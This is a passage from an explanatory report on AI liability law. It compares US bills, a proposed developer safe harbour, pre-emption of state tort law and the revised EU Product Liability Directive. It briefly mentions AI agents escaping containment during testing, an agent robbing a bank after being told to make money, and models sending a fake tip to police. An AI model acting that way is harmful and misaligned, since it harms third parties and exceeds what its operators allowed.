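But the proposal deliberately gives up cause-neutrality. In an earlier example, a filter against criminals prevented more harm than containment of runaway agents at the same price. Under Ball's shield, the filter would not reduce the damages the developer pays, so the developer would buy containment and leave out the more valuable filter unless the certifier required it. If the certifier did require it, the result would be as good as under full liability. But the shield would remove liability's main advantage in cases of misuse, which is that it gives developers a reason to adopt safeguards the authorities have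 not thought of.

Developers would also have a reason to call every accident misuse. If a customer tells an agent to make money and the agent robs a bank, the developer could reply that its terms of service prohibit using the model for unsupervised trading. The more uses a company's terms forbid, the more often it could claim protection. Courts would have to decide whether cases such as that of the delusional user who killed his mother involved misuse or malfunction, a question that negligence law lets them avoid.

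The White House's 2026 policy framework for AI would similarly limit the penalties that states can impose on developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Victims could still claim compensation if "penalties" means only fines. But if the term also covers damages, developers could lose most of their financial reason to stop criminals from misusing their models, while remaining liable for harm caused by their own runaway agents.

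### The administration's case for existing law

By autumn 2026, Bessent and Sacks were presenting existing liability law as an alternative to new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. According to Eastland, President Trump went further and suggested that the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

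On October 9, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The statement specified no consequences for companies that failed to comply.

Lawyers doubt that existing law can do what Bessent wants. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an agent's hacking when no human intended it. He also pointed out that AI companies have no legal duty to report that someone has hacked or exploited their most advanced models. Without a report, the victim may never learn whom to sue.

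The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Bessent's principle is close to Weil's, and economists would largely accept it. The dispute is over whether the law already follows it. The law mostly does when a careless developer's model injures someone, but often doesn't when the developer was careful or the victim lost only money. Changing that requires the legislation the administration would rather avoid.

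Support for that legislation is only narrowly bipartisan. Hawley's call for new rules at the hearing put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act.

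### Could Congress block state tort law?

Tort law is mostly state law, so Congress could weaken developers' liability without mentioning liability. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can forbid states to legislate on a subject at all.

In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but exempt laws on AI use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

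A state that had adopted the ARCH Act would have trouble defending it against such a law, because the act singles out the development and training of AI. The effect on ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone, is less clear. The Supreme Court has decided similar questions by looking closely at Congress's wording. In 2002 it allowed a suit over a boat without a propeller guard, although Congress had barred states from adopting their own "law or regulation" on boat safety. In 2008 it blocked a suit over a heart catheter that federal regulators had approved, because Congress had barred different state "requirements" for medical devices and a duty of care counts as a requirement.

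The exception for deployment could also make a victim's ability to sue depend on what caused the harm. Someone harmed by a customer who used a model to commit a crime would be suing over a deployed model, and could argue that the exception applied. But if an agent escaped during testing and caused the harm, the victim would be suing over development, where the suspension is most likely to apply. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that preserves general tort law.

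On July 23, the sponsors of the June draft introduced its core provisions on frontier oversight as the FRONTIER Act, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. IAPP notes that the draft would have protected auditors from liability. Weil, by contrast, wants the people who assess a model to lose money when they are wrong.

Other federal bills would leave more room for the states. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give victims stronger protection. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted a broader bill that combines pre-emption with liability rules much like the AI LEAD Act's, including the exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, so it would at least replace some of the liability it removed. The draft, which Barnes & Thornburg analyses in *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to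 AI liability*, also has a clause preserving general state law.

### Europe's revised directive

The European Union has already adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, which helps victims of misuse. In a loss-of-control case, the developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though a country may remove that defence. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, would get nothing. Individuals can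 claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss or for property and data used only for work. The directive requires no insurance and adds no charge for near misses.

### The answers compared

| Proposal | Does the cause matter? | Is fault required? | Minimum harm | Is insurance compulsory? | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Not for loss of control; unclear for misuse of a hosted model | No | 100 deaths, 500 injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant infrastructure disruption | No, and it might void voluntary cover | Only through penalties for a minor infrastructure disruption |
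| AI LEAD Act | It covers foreseeable misuse and unexpected behaviour | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | None | No, but customers may have to pay for an insolvent developer | No |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | It covers harm by agents; unclear when a criminal directs them | No | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It covers only hacking by agents | Yes | None reported | None reported | Only as attempted crimes |
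| Ball's safe harbour | Yes, it shields certified developers from misuse claims | As in existing law | None | No | No |
| EU directive | Only if it affects whether there was a defect | A defect, but not carelessness | None | No | No |
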